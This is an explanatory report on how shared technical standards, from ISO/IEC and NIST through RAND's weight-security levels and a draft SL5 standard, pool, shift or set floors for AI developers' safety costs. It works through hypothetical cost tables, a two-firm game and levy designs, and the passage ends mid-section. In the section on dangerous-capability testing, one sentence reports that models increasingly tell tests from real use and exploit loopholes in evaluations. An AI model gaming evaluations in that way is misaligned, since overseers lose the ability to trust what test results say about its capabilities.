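# How shared technical standards spread the cost of safety engineering across AI developers

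## What technical standards are and which safety costs they touch

A technical standard is a published document in which a recognised group has agreed on requirements, methods or definitions for repeated use. Engineers have long relied on standards for screw threads, electrical plugs and water pipes. Over the past decade, standards bodies, the organisations that draft, approve and maintain these documents, have begun to write them for artificial intelligence. Several of these concern safety engineering, which is the work of finding, reducing and testing for the ways a system could cause harm, including securing it against attackers. An AI developer can work out how to do this itself or follow a standard that others have already debated, and the choice affects how much the developer pays for safety engineering and sometimes who pays for it.

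The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) share a vocabulary that contains the usual formal definition of a standard. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in the IEC's online dictionary, defines it as a document "established by consensus and approved by a recognized body" for "common and repeated use". Repeated use matters most for costs, since a method that one firm uses once saves nobody else any work. Consensus does not mean unanimity. Under the rule in ISO/IEC (1994), a draft from JTC 1, the two organizations' joint committee for information technology, needed approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that voted.

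### Four kinds of standard

American law defines technical standards broadly. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes a 1995 statute whose definition includes management practices, product performance, test methods, and formats for exchanging information. These four items are a convenient way to sort the AI documents.

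A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes and has little to do with how its product performs. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) describes ISO/IEC 42001 as the first such standard for AI. A developer could fully meet this kind of standard and still release a model that does badly on a particular safety test.

Product or performance standards set requirements for the product itself. Carnahan and Phelps use the example of a water pipe. A performance standard might specify the pressure the pipe must withstand and let the manufacturer choose the material, while a design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel even if it works well. They recommend performance standards where possible because these leave room for invention. In AI, IEEE 7001-2021, from the Institute of Electrical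 and Electronics Engineers, defines measurable levels of transparency for autonomous systems. Product standards are hard to write for AI. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) says that AI standards in general have developed slowly because people disagree about what AI is, which makes it hard to settle on measures, and because a standard tied to one system architecture may not stay useful for long.

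Test-method standards describe how to measure something, but they can leave open what result is good enough. ISO/IEC 24029-2:2023, for instance, gives a methodology for assessing a neural network's robustness, meaning how well it keeps working when its inputs change or someone tampers with them.

Interface or format standards let products from different makers work together. One AI example is the C2PA specification, from a coalition of technology and media companies. It defines a format for a signed record of how a picture or video was made, including whether its maker used generative AI. Interface standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are at an earlier stage. NIST has an initiative intended to let agents act securely and interoperate.

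Some standards fall into more than one of these categories. One from India's Telecommunication Engineering Centre includes a method for assessing fairness, a rating scale and a certification process.

### Laws, company policies, pledges and certificates

People often use "standard" loosely for several other things, including laws. A law binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it. The EU's AI Act, for example, bans some uses of AI and puts heavy duties on others that it classes as high-risk. Agarwal and Nene point out that such a law can make a fairness assessment compulsory without specifying the methods, benchmarks or tools for carrying one out. Standards can supply that detail. They are voluntary by default, though a contract or a law can give them force. The EU does this with harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests to match legal requirements.

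A company's own safety policy may be stricter than any published standard. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the safeguards on a model to how dangerous its capabilities are, is a well-known company policy from a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models). But Anthropic wrote the policy and can change it without anyone else's agreement. Customers also lack a common measure for comparing two suppliers when each supplier has its own policy.

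Voluntary pledges involve more than one party but usually contain much less detail. In September 2026 President Trump asked leading AI companies to police themselves under a voluntary safety pact, and ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that the administration had not said how it would monitor the companies. A pledge can later become a standard. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) describes a White House plan to implement its Accord on Super Intelligence with six frontier developers. Under the plan, the Director of National Intelligence may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards.

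A certificate is a statement that a particular organisation or product meets a standard. ISO writes standards but issues no certificates, so no company can truthfully call itself "certified by ISO". Some standards are also unsuited to certification. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2010) made this point about ISO 26000, a standard on social responsibility that offers guidance and contains no requirements for an auditor to check. Much of what NIST publishes on AI is similar. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft that collects preliminary practices for benchmark tests, for voluntary adoption. NIST considers consistent practice in this field to be "only beginning to emerge".

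### From a standard to a certificate that others can trust

Suppose a hospital will buy an AI model only from a developer that meets a certain management-system standard. Someone then has to check that the developer meets it. Any such check is called conformity assessment, whether the developer or an outsider does it. Carnahan and Phelps break it into steps. An assessor gathers evidence by testing, inspection or audit, and someone reviews that evidence and decides whether it demonstrates that the requirements have been met. If it does, someone issues a statement saying so.

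The developer may do all of this itself and sign a supplier's declaration of conformity. Carnahan and Phelps write that firms generally take this cheap route when little would go wrong if the product failed to conform, when penalties for false claims are adequate, or when bad products can be taken off the market. The most capable AI models may not fit that description. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), nobody can recall the copies.

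If the hospital wants more than the developer's word, the developer can hire a certification body. Certification is a written confirmation, from a body independent of both seller and buyer, that the developer meets the standard. Independence is essential to the term, and IAF's *Self-Certification Is Not a Real Thing* (2017) objected to companies that announce they have certified themselves. For a management-system standard, the certifier's auditors compare the developer's written policies with the requirements and check whether staff follow them. The auditors later repeat some or all of these checks to keep the certificate valid, which is called surveillance, so the developer pays for certification more than once.

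Accreditation gives the hospital a reason to trust the certifier. An accreditation body examines the certification body and officially confirms that it is competent to certify. ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies to bodies that certify management systems, and ISO/IEC 17011 applies to accreditation bodies. Accreditation bodies are at the top of the chain, so they declare their own conformity, and they may also submit to assessment by their peers. A new organisation, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, has taken over the international coordination of this work from two older bodies, including the IAF. Accreditation is optional, and according to ISO a certifier without it is not necessarily disreputable.

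None of these layers can make up for a standard that covers the wrong thing. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot. If the aim is electrical safety, a standard that covers the cord but not the heating element is not enough, no matter how carefully someone checks the cord. AI has similar gaps. NAAIMES (2026), an international network for AI measurement and evaluation, published best practices for AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves. The document excludes red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and leaves the difficulties specific to testing AI agents to other publications. A developer that followed it fully would still need other sources of methods for both areas.

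### The main bodies

SC 42, the AI subcommittee of JTC 1, produces most of the international standards, including ISO/IEC 42001. In Europe, CEN (the European Committee for Standardization) and CENELEC (its electrotechnical counterpart) draft the standards meant to accompany the AI Act.

The US Commerce Department's AI centre began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in 2026. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's tasks include testing models for national-security risks and working with NIST staff to help industry develop voluntary standards. Its budget is small for that job. ABC News put it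 at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

The UK counterpart, the AI Security Institute, is a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, sometimes with the American centre. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry association that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 to develop and share safety practices. Of these organisations, only SC 42 and the two European ones belong to the formal standards system. The others mostly produce tests, guidelines and shared practices, which a standards body may later adopt.

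### What a developer pays for

A developer's spending on safety engineering falls into four groups: inventing a method, applying it to each model, proving the result to customers and regulators, and keeping the method up to date. These costs change in different ways as the company grows. A fixed cost does not grow with the number of models, users or sales, but it can recur every year.

Inventing a method is a fixed cost, which a developer pays once per method. For example, evaluators who test whether a model gives people dangerous help measure "uplift", meaning how much more someone can accomplish with the model than without it. They have to decide whom to recruit, which tasks to set, how long to allow and what counts as success, and a poor decision on any of these can spoil the result. A firm with one model has to make the same decisions as a firm with twenty, but somebody else could do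 this work for it. In NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), CAISSI asked for public comments on a draft guide to measuring uplift, with a deadline in February 2027. Safeguards and security have similar design costs, and NIST (2026) listed new technical standards for high-security AI data centres among its planned work.

Applying a method costs money again with every model, because it takes computing power and staff to run the tests, read the results and fix what is wrong. Shared tools can make each round cheaper. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme reported by Defense One (2026), gives developers common data, metrics and scoring, and tests models on data they have not seen before. It starts with image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Developers still have to test every new model, and new models arrive quickly. The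 Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, CAISI assessed it, and Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, 59 days after GLM-5.2.

A developer that knows its model passed a test may still have to prove it to others, which is a separate expense. It assembles records, answers customers' questionnaires, pays auditors and files reports. ISO notes that the requirements behind a conformity assessment may come from standards, regulations or contracts. Preparing the basic documentation is largely a fixed cost. The other costs recur, and they grow with each surveillance visit and with the number of customers and regulators who want their own answers in their own formats.

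The cost of keeping a method up to date is the easiest to overlook. It recurs for as long as the method is in use but hardly depends on how many models a firm has, so it is a recurring fixed cost. It includes changing a test that no longer measures what it should, but not running an existing test on a new model, which counts as applying the method. Narayanan and colleagues drew a related lesson from cybersecurity, where standards need incremental updates because the threats keep changing. The burden is probably heavier for AI at present, because some of its methods are barely settled. *NIST AI 800-4* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) found growing demand for monitoring AI systems after their release, while best practices, validated methods and even a common terminology were still at an early stage.

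Standards can also change for political reasons. The same NIST list that mentions data centres includes a revision of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide to managing AI risks. The revision is meant to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. A firm that had based its internal paperwork on the old text might have to review that paperwork, even if its models hadn't changed.

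## When a common standard lowers the total cost of safety work

A developer pays one fixed cost to invent a safety method and another to keep it up to date. A common standard can spread both costs, but "spreading the cost" can mean three things, and only one of them lowers the total cost.

Cost pooling means doing a piece of work once for several firms, which lowers the total cost. Five developers that each need to test whether a model helps people make weapons can design one test together for less than the cost of designing five separately. Cost shifting moves a cost from one party to another without lowering the total. A hospital that stops checking AI models itself and makes the developer hire an auditor saves money, but the developer now pays for the checks. A common floor is a minimum that every firm has to meet, so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones by skipping the work.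 It usually raises total spending on safety, because firms that spent little have to spend more.

A single standard can both let firms share safety work with their rivals and let them shift costs to their suppliers. A firm that reports lower safety costs after adopting one may have done either, and its accounts alone won't show which.

### The pooling argument and its arithmetic

The case for pooling rests on four premises:

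1. The firms need the same work.
2. Someone can write the work down well enough for another firm to use it.
3. Sharing it gives away no decisive advantage.
4. Enough firms adopt the result to repay the cost of producing it.

If these conditions hold, a joint method saves money. In a hypothetical example, five firms working alone would each spend $10 million designing a method for the same evaluation, or $50 million in total. A joint version costs $14 million, more than any one firm's own version, because the firms have to meet, argue and write for outside readers. Each firm then spends $1 million adapting the joint method to its own systems. The total is $14 million + 5 × $1 million = $19 million, a saving of $31 million.

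For *n* firms, separate methods cost 10*n* in total and the joint method costs 14 + *n*. The joint method is cheaper when 14 + *n* < 10*n*, or *n* > 14/9 ≈ 1.56, so it lowers the total cost when at least two firms take part.

| Firms | Separate methods ($m) | Joint method ($m) | Saving ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | −5 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| 3 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5 | 50 | 19 | 31 |

The result depends heavily on the cost of adaptation. If the firms' needs differ so much that each spends $6 million on adaptation, the condition becomes *n* > 14/(10 − 6) = 3.5. At least four firms are then needed to save money, and five save only $6 million. At $8 million each, five firms would spend more together than they would separately. Firms can therefore benefit from sharing work that is only roughly the same, but they save less as their needs differ more.

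Each firm still pays to run the tests on its own models. If each tests four models a year at $2 million a model, the five firms spend $40 million a year on testing, whoever designed the method. A common standard lowers their first-year total from $90 million to $59 million. The $31 million saving is about a third of their first-year spending, compared with 62% if testing is left out. Over three years at the same pace, it is 18%.

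The comparison with $50 million also assumes that all five firms would have paid for a method anyway. If only two would have, their separate work would have cost $20 million, and the joint version saves just $1 million. But three more firms would have a usable method, which could matter more for safety than the savings. O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung stress this benefit in their work on standards for very advanced AI. A firm with a good standard to refer to needs less trial and error, so more firms adopt the practice.

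Chip makers have pooled work of this kind. One dominant supplier used to develop the standards each time the industry moved to a new size of silicon wafer. *Standardization in Technology-Based Markets* (Tassey, 1999) reports that by the time of the 300-millimetre wafer, this had become too risky for any single manufacturer, and an international consortium took it on. Chip makers had an extra reason to agree on standards, since they needed equipment that fitted the new wafers. AI developers don't have this reason, because they can run quite different safety tests without compatibility problems.

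### Protecting model weights

Any developer that keeps its model weights secret faces much the same thieves. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited estimates that GPT-4 cost $78 million to train and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. Someone who stole the weights would avoid that expense, would need little more than the computing power to run the model, and could also remove its safeguards.

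RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them staff at frontier AI companies. The researchers sorted attackers into five categories by resources and skill and compiled a list of ways to steal weights. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, counts 38 distinct methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The experts then estimated how feasible each method would be for each category of attacker, revised their estimates over several rounds and argued about them in workshops.

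The RAND report defines five security levels, each matched to a stronger attacker. Security Level 1 (SL1) is enough to stop amateurs. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, one of the report's authors, explains that SL2 stops professionals looking for an easy target but not crime syndicates or insiders. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, matches SL3 to those syndicates and insiders. The top levels concern states, and a system at SL5 could plausibly withstand a top-priority operation by the world's most capable hacking institutions.

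Many developers' published policies suggest that they need this work. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the non-profit evaluator METR, found measures to secure weights in the policies of 11 companies. A developer that publishes its weights is an exception, because the weights are no longer secret.

Agreeing on security goals is easier than specifying the work needed to meet them. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's level numbers to refer to the goals and principles behind them, but not to the concrete measures RAND listed. RAND had warned that those measures were not a complete standard. Two firms could therefore both aim for SL3 and build different defences. They would share a vocabulary that helps them talk to governments or each other, but little engineering work.

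Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) give more engineering detail in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which they drafted for a non-profit task force. The task force's technical group has about 100 members, including security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre operators. The draft is an overlay on NIST SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls that many high-security organisations already use, so its control section mainly covers what SL5 adds or changes. Adapting should therefore be cheap for a firm that already follows the catalogue.

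Some of the draft's requirements are specific enough to build from. The network that holds the models must have no connection to outside networks. Every entrance to a protected area must have two sets of interlocking doors, so that nobody can slip in behind an employee. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop a thief from copying the weights out even if the other defences fail. The draft leaves other decisions to each organisation, such as which commands need two people's approval and which models are dangerous enough to need SL5. On a few points, nobody yet knows what the standard should require. Thiergart and colleagues list as open whether private employers can vet staff well enough without government help, whether anyone can reliably detect malicious content in incoming data, and whether long-distance links between sites can be safe from state attackers. Firms could pool research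 on these questions.

Rival developers seem willing to help each other with security. The acknowledgements in the SL5 draft include OpenAI's chief information security officer (CISO) and Anthropic's deputy CISO, although being listed does not imply endorsement. A firm loses little by describing a good security measure, since a rival can't use it to build a better model. American law also gives genuine standard-setting special antitrust protection, which O'Keefe and colleagues think makes it a less risky way for AI labs to work together.

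This openness has limits. RAND notes that developers have security information they can't responsibly disclose, and attackers would read a public standard too. Some of what developers protect is also commercially valuable. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) adapts the earlier framework to the techniques behind a model, some of which a person could give away in a short conversation. Engineers from competing firms would struggle to discuss in detail how they protect a technique without coming close to describing it.

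A few adopters would probably be enough to repay the cost of drafting a security standard, but most of the money goes into facilities. Nevo estimates that building full-scale SL5 data centres would take tens of billions of dollars. Firms that share a specification still have to pay for their own buildings unless they share those too. Nevo proposes something like that, with government-owned facilities run by public-private partnerships.

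Developers may be able to pool more of the cost of security features in chips. According to Thiergart and colleagues, these features take years to develop in AI chips, and customers must get involved while the manufacturer is still planning the design. If several developers asked for the same features, the manufacturer could design them once and recover the cost across all its customers.

### Testing for dangerous capabilities

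Evaluations look easier to share, since a developer can adopt a test without constructing a facility. METR found that nine companies' policies include capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer promises stronger safeguards. The developer needs an evaluation to find out whether a model has reached a threshold.

The firms' needs overlap less than that count suggests. METR observed that xAI and Magic rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks, unlike most of the others. A company that acts on a benchmark score and one that relies more on expert judgement may want different tests for the same danger. Some thresholds are also defined in terms of a single company. Google DeepMind's highest threshold for AI research is a model that can fully automate, at about the same cost, the work of any Google research team focused on improving AI capabilities. Another developer could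 borrow the idea but would have to rebuild the test around its own researchers.

Evaluators can write down a procedure, and CAISSI's draft guide to measuring uplift is an attempt to do so, but tests of AI age quickly. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Published questions may also end up in developers' training data. Firms could publish the procedure and leave the questions with a trusted outsider, but somebody would have to keep writing new ones.

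The case for pooling can be stronger when tests go out of date quickly, because each revision is another fixed cost that firms can share. If each of the five firms in the example would spend $2 million a year keeping its own test current, and a joint revision costs $3 million a year, pooling saves them $7 million a year on top of the original $31 million. This works only if the firms can agree on revisions quickly enough for the test to stay useful.

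Test methods are usually safe to share with competitors. Tassey groups them with standards that tend to be competitively neutral, at least within an industry, because they help firms measure or make a product without giving any one seller an edge. Evaluations of frontier models are a partial exception. A good test is designed to bring out the most a model can do, so Google DeepMind's evaluators add scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and use tools) and extra computing power. The same techniques can make a model better at ordinary paid work, so a developer might share its test tasks but not its techniques. Rivals have already published some general material together. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) described the safeguards that its members use or study and the known limitations of those safeguards.

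In the example, two firms are enough to pay for the design, but a test method becomes more useful with each further adopter because more results are comparable. Without a common method, according to Tassey, competing sellers tend to introduce their own tests as a market grows. These tests give different results, and buyers have to spend money working out which one is accurate.

### Why firms wait for others to pay

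Someone still has to pay the $14 million. If all five firms split it equally, each pays $2.8 million plus $1 million for adaptation. A firm that contributes nothing and waits for publication pays only the $1 million.

Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. Charles Kindleberger discussed standards as public goods in a 1983 essay, reprinted in *The Economics of Standards*. Public goods encourage free riding, or using the good while others pay for it. In *The Economics of Standardization*, a review for the British government, Swann (2010) considers free riding natural in standard-setting. A consumer who takes part bears the whole cost of participation, while most of the benefit goes to other people.

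In the example, free riding shifts much of the cost onto two firms but doesn't raise the total. Suppose the firms that join split the $14 million equally and anyone may use the result. With five members, each pays $3.8 million, so any one of them would do better to leave and pay $1 million. The same is true with four members or three. With two members, each pays $8 million, and neither gains by leaving. If one left, the other would also quit, because carrying on alone would cost $15 million and a private method costs $10 million. Both would then pay $10 million. With both staying and the three free riders paying $1 million each, the total is still $19 million.

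It is also possible that no firm joins. A firm that expects the others to stay out would pay $15 million to start the project alone, so it builds its own method or goes without one. If all five reason this way, they spend $50 million between them or leave some models untested.

Swann discusses one remedy, the "club good", in which those who benefit form a group to share the costs. He thinks coordination is often too expensive for this to work, at least for scattered groups such as consumers. A handful of frontier developers should find coordination easier. But to make outsiders pay, a club has to withhold the standard from them, which is a serious drawback for safety because the firms that stay outside may need it most.

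Selling copies won't raise much either. O'Keefe and colleagues note that standards often cost hundreds of dollars each. At $300 a copy, the club would have to sell about 47,000 to recover $14 million. Tassey observes that test methods and similar standards often depend on both industry and government money for similar reasons.

### The common floor as a game between two firms

Pooling makes safety work cheaper, but a firm may still prefer to skip it. Nevo gives two reasons why AI companies spend less on security than would be best for society: a company bears only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises its system, and it falls behind if it spends heavily while its competitors do not.

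A small game, again with invented numbers, separates these reasons. Firms A and B each choose to be careful or careless. Each would earn $50 million before safety costs, and being careful costs $10 million. If only one firm is careless, it releases its products sooner and takes $15 million in profit from the other. Each careless firm also creates a risk of an accident that would damage trust in the whole industry, at an expected cost of $8 million to each firm. The table gives A's profit first and B's second.

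| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 40, 40 | 17, 57 |
| **A is careless** | 57, 17 | 34, 34 |

A earns $17 million more by being careless, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both are careless and earn $34 million each, although each would earn $40 million if both were careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A minimum safety standard that binds both firms removes the careless option. Each firm ends up $6 million better off, even though together they spend $20 million on safety that they would not otherwise have spent.

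Pooling can't replace the floor in this game. Even if being careful cost nothing, a careless firm would still take $15 million from its rival and lose only $8 million to the added risk. A published standard that the firms may ignore doesn't change the payoffs either, so a law, a contract or some other pressure has to back it.

Customers might provide some of that pressure. Suppose they can tell which firm is careful and prefer it, so that a careless firm loses $5 million of profit to a careful rival instead of gaining $15 million. Being careless then leaves it $3 million worse off. A standard could help by giving customers something definite to ask for.

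Firms have less reason to agree on a floor if most of the harm falls on outsiders. If the expected cost of an accident to each firm drops from $8 million to $4 million and the other numbers in the table stay the same, two careless firms earn $42 million each, more than the $40 million each would earn if both were careful. They then have no reason to agree on a floor, even one that binds them both. If each careless firm also exposes the public to an expected harm of $30 million, the public bears $60 million in expected harm so that the firms can gain $4 million between them. An agreement within the industry can stop a race that hurts the firms themselves, but the firms can't be expected to set the floor as high as the public would want.

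Google DeepMind (2025) called weight security a "collective-action problem" and asked for faster work on common industry standards. In its 2026 framework, the company recommends SL4 for a model that could automate AI research, but says that the whole field has to take this on. Under that framework, the company may judge its security adequate if it at least matches what others apply to similar models. A rival with poor security could therefore lower the level that Google DeepMind considers sufficient, although the company says that its security may often exceed its recommendations.

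Google's reasoning differs a little from the game because it is concerned more about wasted effort than about losing customers. A thief who can steal an equally capable model elsewhere doesn't need Google's. Any company has an interest in explaining why it should not have to move first, so Google's statements are weak evidence that competition leaves it no choice. They do show that it has not committed to the higher level regardless of what others do.

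A minimum standard also helps lagging firms more than leading ones. In a reply to O'Keefe and colleagues, a reader who had written an earlier report on AI standards said that standards spread good practice from leading firms to the rest but have difficulty influencing the leaders. This is a limitation for frontier AI, where the leaders build the most capable models and may encounter new dangers before anyone has a practice to standardise.

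### When the shared method is poor or late

If five firms use the same method, they share any blind spot it has. Five teams working separately would make different mistakes, and one might notice what another missed. O'Keefe and colleagues list a preference for uniformity over experimentation as a drawback of relying on standards.

A poor standard can also be hard to leave. Tassey gives the example of DOS, which he considers clearly inferior to Apple's operating system. DOS dominated personal computing for more than a decade because users and software makers had invested so much in it. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner studied the problem in a 1985 paper that *The Economics of Standards* also reprints. In their model, firms with the same preferences and full information move together to a better standard. But if each firm is unsure whether the others will follow, they may all stay with the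 old one even when every firm would rather switch.

Safety tests should be easier to replace than operating systems. Tassey says test methods don't have the same controlling effect on a market, although badly designed or badly timed ones still do harm. A standards body can also reduce the uncertainty in Farrell and Saloner's model by letting firms agree on a date to switch, but it has to keep its documents under review for this to work. Swann compares removing outdated standards to pruning fruit trees, and he doubts it will happen unless somebody takes responsibility for it.

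A performance standard is less likely to lock in a poor method, because each firm chooses how to meet it. Google DeepMind keeps a similar freedom by adopting RAND's goals without its measures. But each firm then has to do more of its own engineering. If adaptation in the earlier example costs $5 million per firm instead of $1 million, the total rises from $19 million to $39 million, which removes about two-thirds of the saving. A performance standard is also of little use when firms want to share an evaluation method, because it doesn't specify one.

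Setting a standard by committee takes time, and the delay adds to the cost. Swann reports that some people in fast-moving industries such as telecommunications regard the formal bodies as hopelessly slow. *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) compares negotiation in a standards body with following a leader, letting each firm choose for itself, and using converters between incompatible products. The paths differ in how likely they are to end in agreement and in how much time and resources they take, but the alternatives to a committee also take some of both.

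An AI developer that releases a new model every few months needs some way to test its models while a committee works on the standard. Suppose each of the five firms builds a temporary method for $4 million while it waits. The total rises from $19 million to $39 million, which is still less than the $50 million they would spend without a common standard. The saving disappears once the temporary methods reach $6.2 million each.

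A smaller group can start sooner than a formal body. The SL5 task force began work in March 2025 and had a first draft a year later. Its members concentrated on requirements that take years to meet, such as secure buildings and chips. A formal body could take up such a draft later and consult more widely. Swann thinks consumers and other outsiders have a legitimate interest in standards, since these shape the products they will later have to use. Firms that follow the early draft risk the final version being different. They might then need a few weeks to rewrite a test procedure, but they could also have to rebuild a data centre.

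## How standards bodies divide the work and the bill

Formal standards bodies such as ISO and the IEC write very little of their standards themselves. They provide rules, a timetable and a secretariat, while engineers, lawyers and academics write the text and their employers pay their salaries. The price of the finished document is therefore a poor guide to what it cost to make, and a firm whose staff helped write a standard may have paid far more towards it than a firm that only bought copies.

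### From proposal to revision

Before anyone proposes a standard, someone has to decide that the subject is ready for one, which is difficult for advanced AI. *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* (Roberts and Ziosi, 2025) finds significant ambiguity about what to standardise, when, and who should do it. Researchers outside the standards bodies do some of the early sorting. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares AI developers' safety frameworks with risk management standards, and a committee needs such a comparison to see what is missing. The time that the memo's 23 authors spent on it won't appear in any standards body's accounts.

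ISO's formal process starts with a proposal, usually from a national body, that sets out the scope and often includes an outline. The proposer pays for this preparation. Committee members then have about 12 weeks to vote. Under ISO's general rules, two-thirds of the participating members that vote must approve, and four or five of them must also promise to supply experts. The second condition stops countries from approving work that nobody is willing to staff.

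Drafting comes next and costs the most. A working group of experts writes successive versions, often for a year or more, and their employers cover salaries and travel. Suppose 40 experts each give a tenth of their time for three years, and each costs an employer $300,000 a year. That is 12 person-years, or $3.6 million, excluding travel. The standards bodies keep any income from sales, while the employers get early knowledge of the text and a say in it. A large developer can lend several people, but a start-up with 15 staff probably can't spare one.

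Experts sometimes can't agree on how to verify that a kind of system is safe. If they leave the method out of the standard, makers of that system will have no way to comply.

Once the working group has a reasonable draft, the committee circulates it for comment, typically for two to four months. In each country a mirror committee (a national group that follows the international one) collects views from local firms and others. Some national bodies charge firms to take part. The working group has to deal with the comments, so a long list means more hours of work for the editor, whose employer pays for them.

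The main vote lasts 12 weeks, after up to eight weeks for translation. Each country has one vote, regardless of how many experts it lent. Two-thirds of the participating members must vote in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes may be against, which is close to the 75% rule that JTC 1 had in 1994. If technical changes are made to the text after that, members vote again for eight weeks. National bodies pay for this voting, and one of them also runs the committee's secretariat. ANSI does this for SC 42, the AI subcommittee.

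ISO says a standard usually takes about three years from proposal to publication, though it has faster tracks of 18 and 24 months. ISO and its national members then sell the document, most often for a few tens to a few hundred Swiss francs.

The committee must review the standard at least every five years and decide whether to confirm, revise or withdraw it. A revision goes through much of the same process and needs experts again. Committees can start a revision early, and they will probably have to do so for AI standards.

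### Four ways to raise the money

Experts on loan do the drafting, but someone still has to pay for secretariats, editing, ballots and, in newer proposals, model testing. Standards bodies have four usual sources of money, and most use more than one.

When a standards body sells its documents, users pay, including those who contributed nothing to the drafting. A price of a few hundred dollars is trivial for a frontier developer but may deter a student or a small firm that needs several related standards. A body that depends on sales can't easily give its documents away. ISO's income comes mainly from sales and from its national members' subscriptions.

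Membership fees allow a standards body to publish its standards for free. The World Wide Web Consortium, which develops standards for the web, is funded this way. In the early 2020s it charged a large American company about $77,000 a year and a small start-up a few thousand. This model has the free-riding problem described earlier, because firms can read the standards without joining. Members therefore need another reason to pay, usually influence over what the standards say.

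Public money avoids that problem because taxpayers can't opt out. NIST publishes its AI guidance for free, without requiring membership. But the work depends on politics and budgets. CAISI is short of money for its tasks and has had trouble keeping a leader. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that its director, Chris Fall, left in July, leaving it without a permanent head.

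A levy charges every firm in an industry according to its size. In the earlier example, keeping the joint test up to date cost $3 million a year. If the five firms had hypothetical revenues totaling $36 billion a year, a levy of about 0.0083% of revenue would raise the same amount as a flat annual fee of $600,000 from each firm.

| Firm's annual revenue | Equal fee | Equal fee as share of revenue | Proportional levy |
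|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $600,000 | 0.003% | $1,667,000 |
| $10 billion | $600,000 | 0.006% | $833,000 |
| $5 billion | $600,000 | 0.012% | $417,000 |
| $900 million | $600,000 | 0.067% | $75,000 |
| $100 million | $600,000 | 0.6% | $8,000 |

The total is the same in both columns, so choosing between them only shifts costs among the firms. The choice could still affect pooling, because the smallest firm might leave over a $600,000 fee, while an $8,000 fee would hardly matter to it.

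### What FINRA charges

The best-known example of such a levy is the one charged by the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms. FINRA writes rules for brokers, examines them and disciplines them. Its members pay for most of this through an assessment on their revenue, a charge for each registered employee, a fee on certain trades, and fees for registrations and other services.

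The revenue assessment works like income tax, with a separate rate for each slice of revenue. For much of the 2010s, firms with up to $5 billion in revenue paid the following rates.

| Slice of annual revenue | Charge on that slice |
|---|---|
| Up to $1 million | $1,200 flat |
| $1 million to $10 million | 0.1215% |
| $10 million to $25 million | 0.2599% |
| $25 million to $50 million | 0.0518% |
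| $50 million to $100 million | 0.0365% |
| $100 million to $5 billion | 0.0397% |

Under FINRA's earlier rates, a broker with $10 million in revenue paid $1,200 + 0.1215% × $9 million = $12,135, or 0.12% of revenue. A broker with $25 million paid $51,120, or 0.20%, the largest share of the three examples here. A broker with $1 billion paid $439,620, or 0.044%. A very small firm could pay an even larger share, since the flat $1,200 charge alone is 0.4% of $300,000. FINRA has since raised its rates, so these figures are better for showing how a levy can vary with revenue than for predicting a broker's bill today.

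An AI body that copied this design would have to choose its own slices and decide whether to base fees on revenue. A new developer may have almost no revenue and still train a model that is expensive to test. Charging for each model tested would match the bill to the work more closely, but it would give developers a reason to argue that a model doesn't need testing. The body could also charge by the computing power used in training, in which case the fees would fall mainly on developers of the largest models.

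American law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join FINRA, so they can't avoid its levy by leaving. No AI body has this advantage yet.

### Consortia and shared tools

Firms have avoided the three-year wait by forming consortia, groups of organisations that agree to write specifications together under their own rules. A consortium can choose its members and skip the national votes. The coalition behind C2PA works this way, and more groups have formed to work on AI security and assessment.

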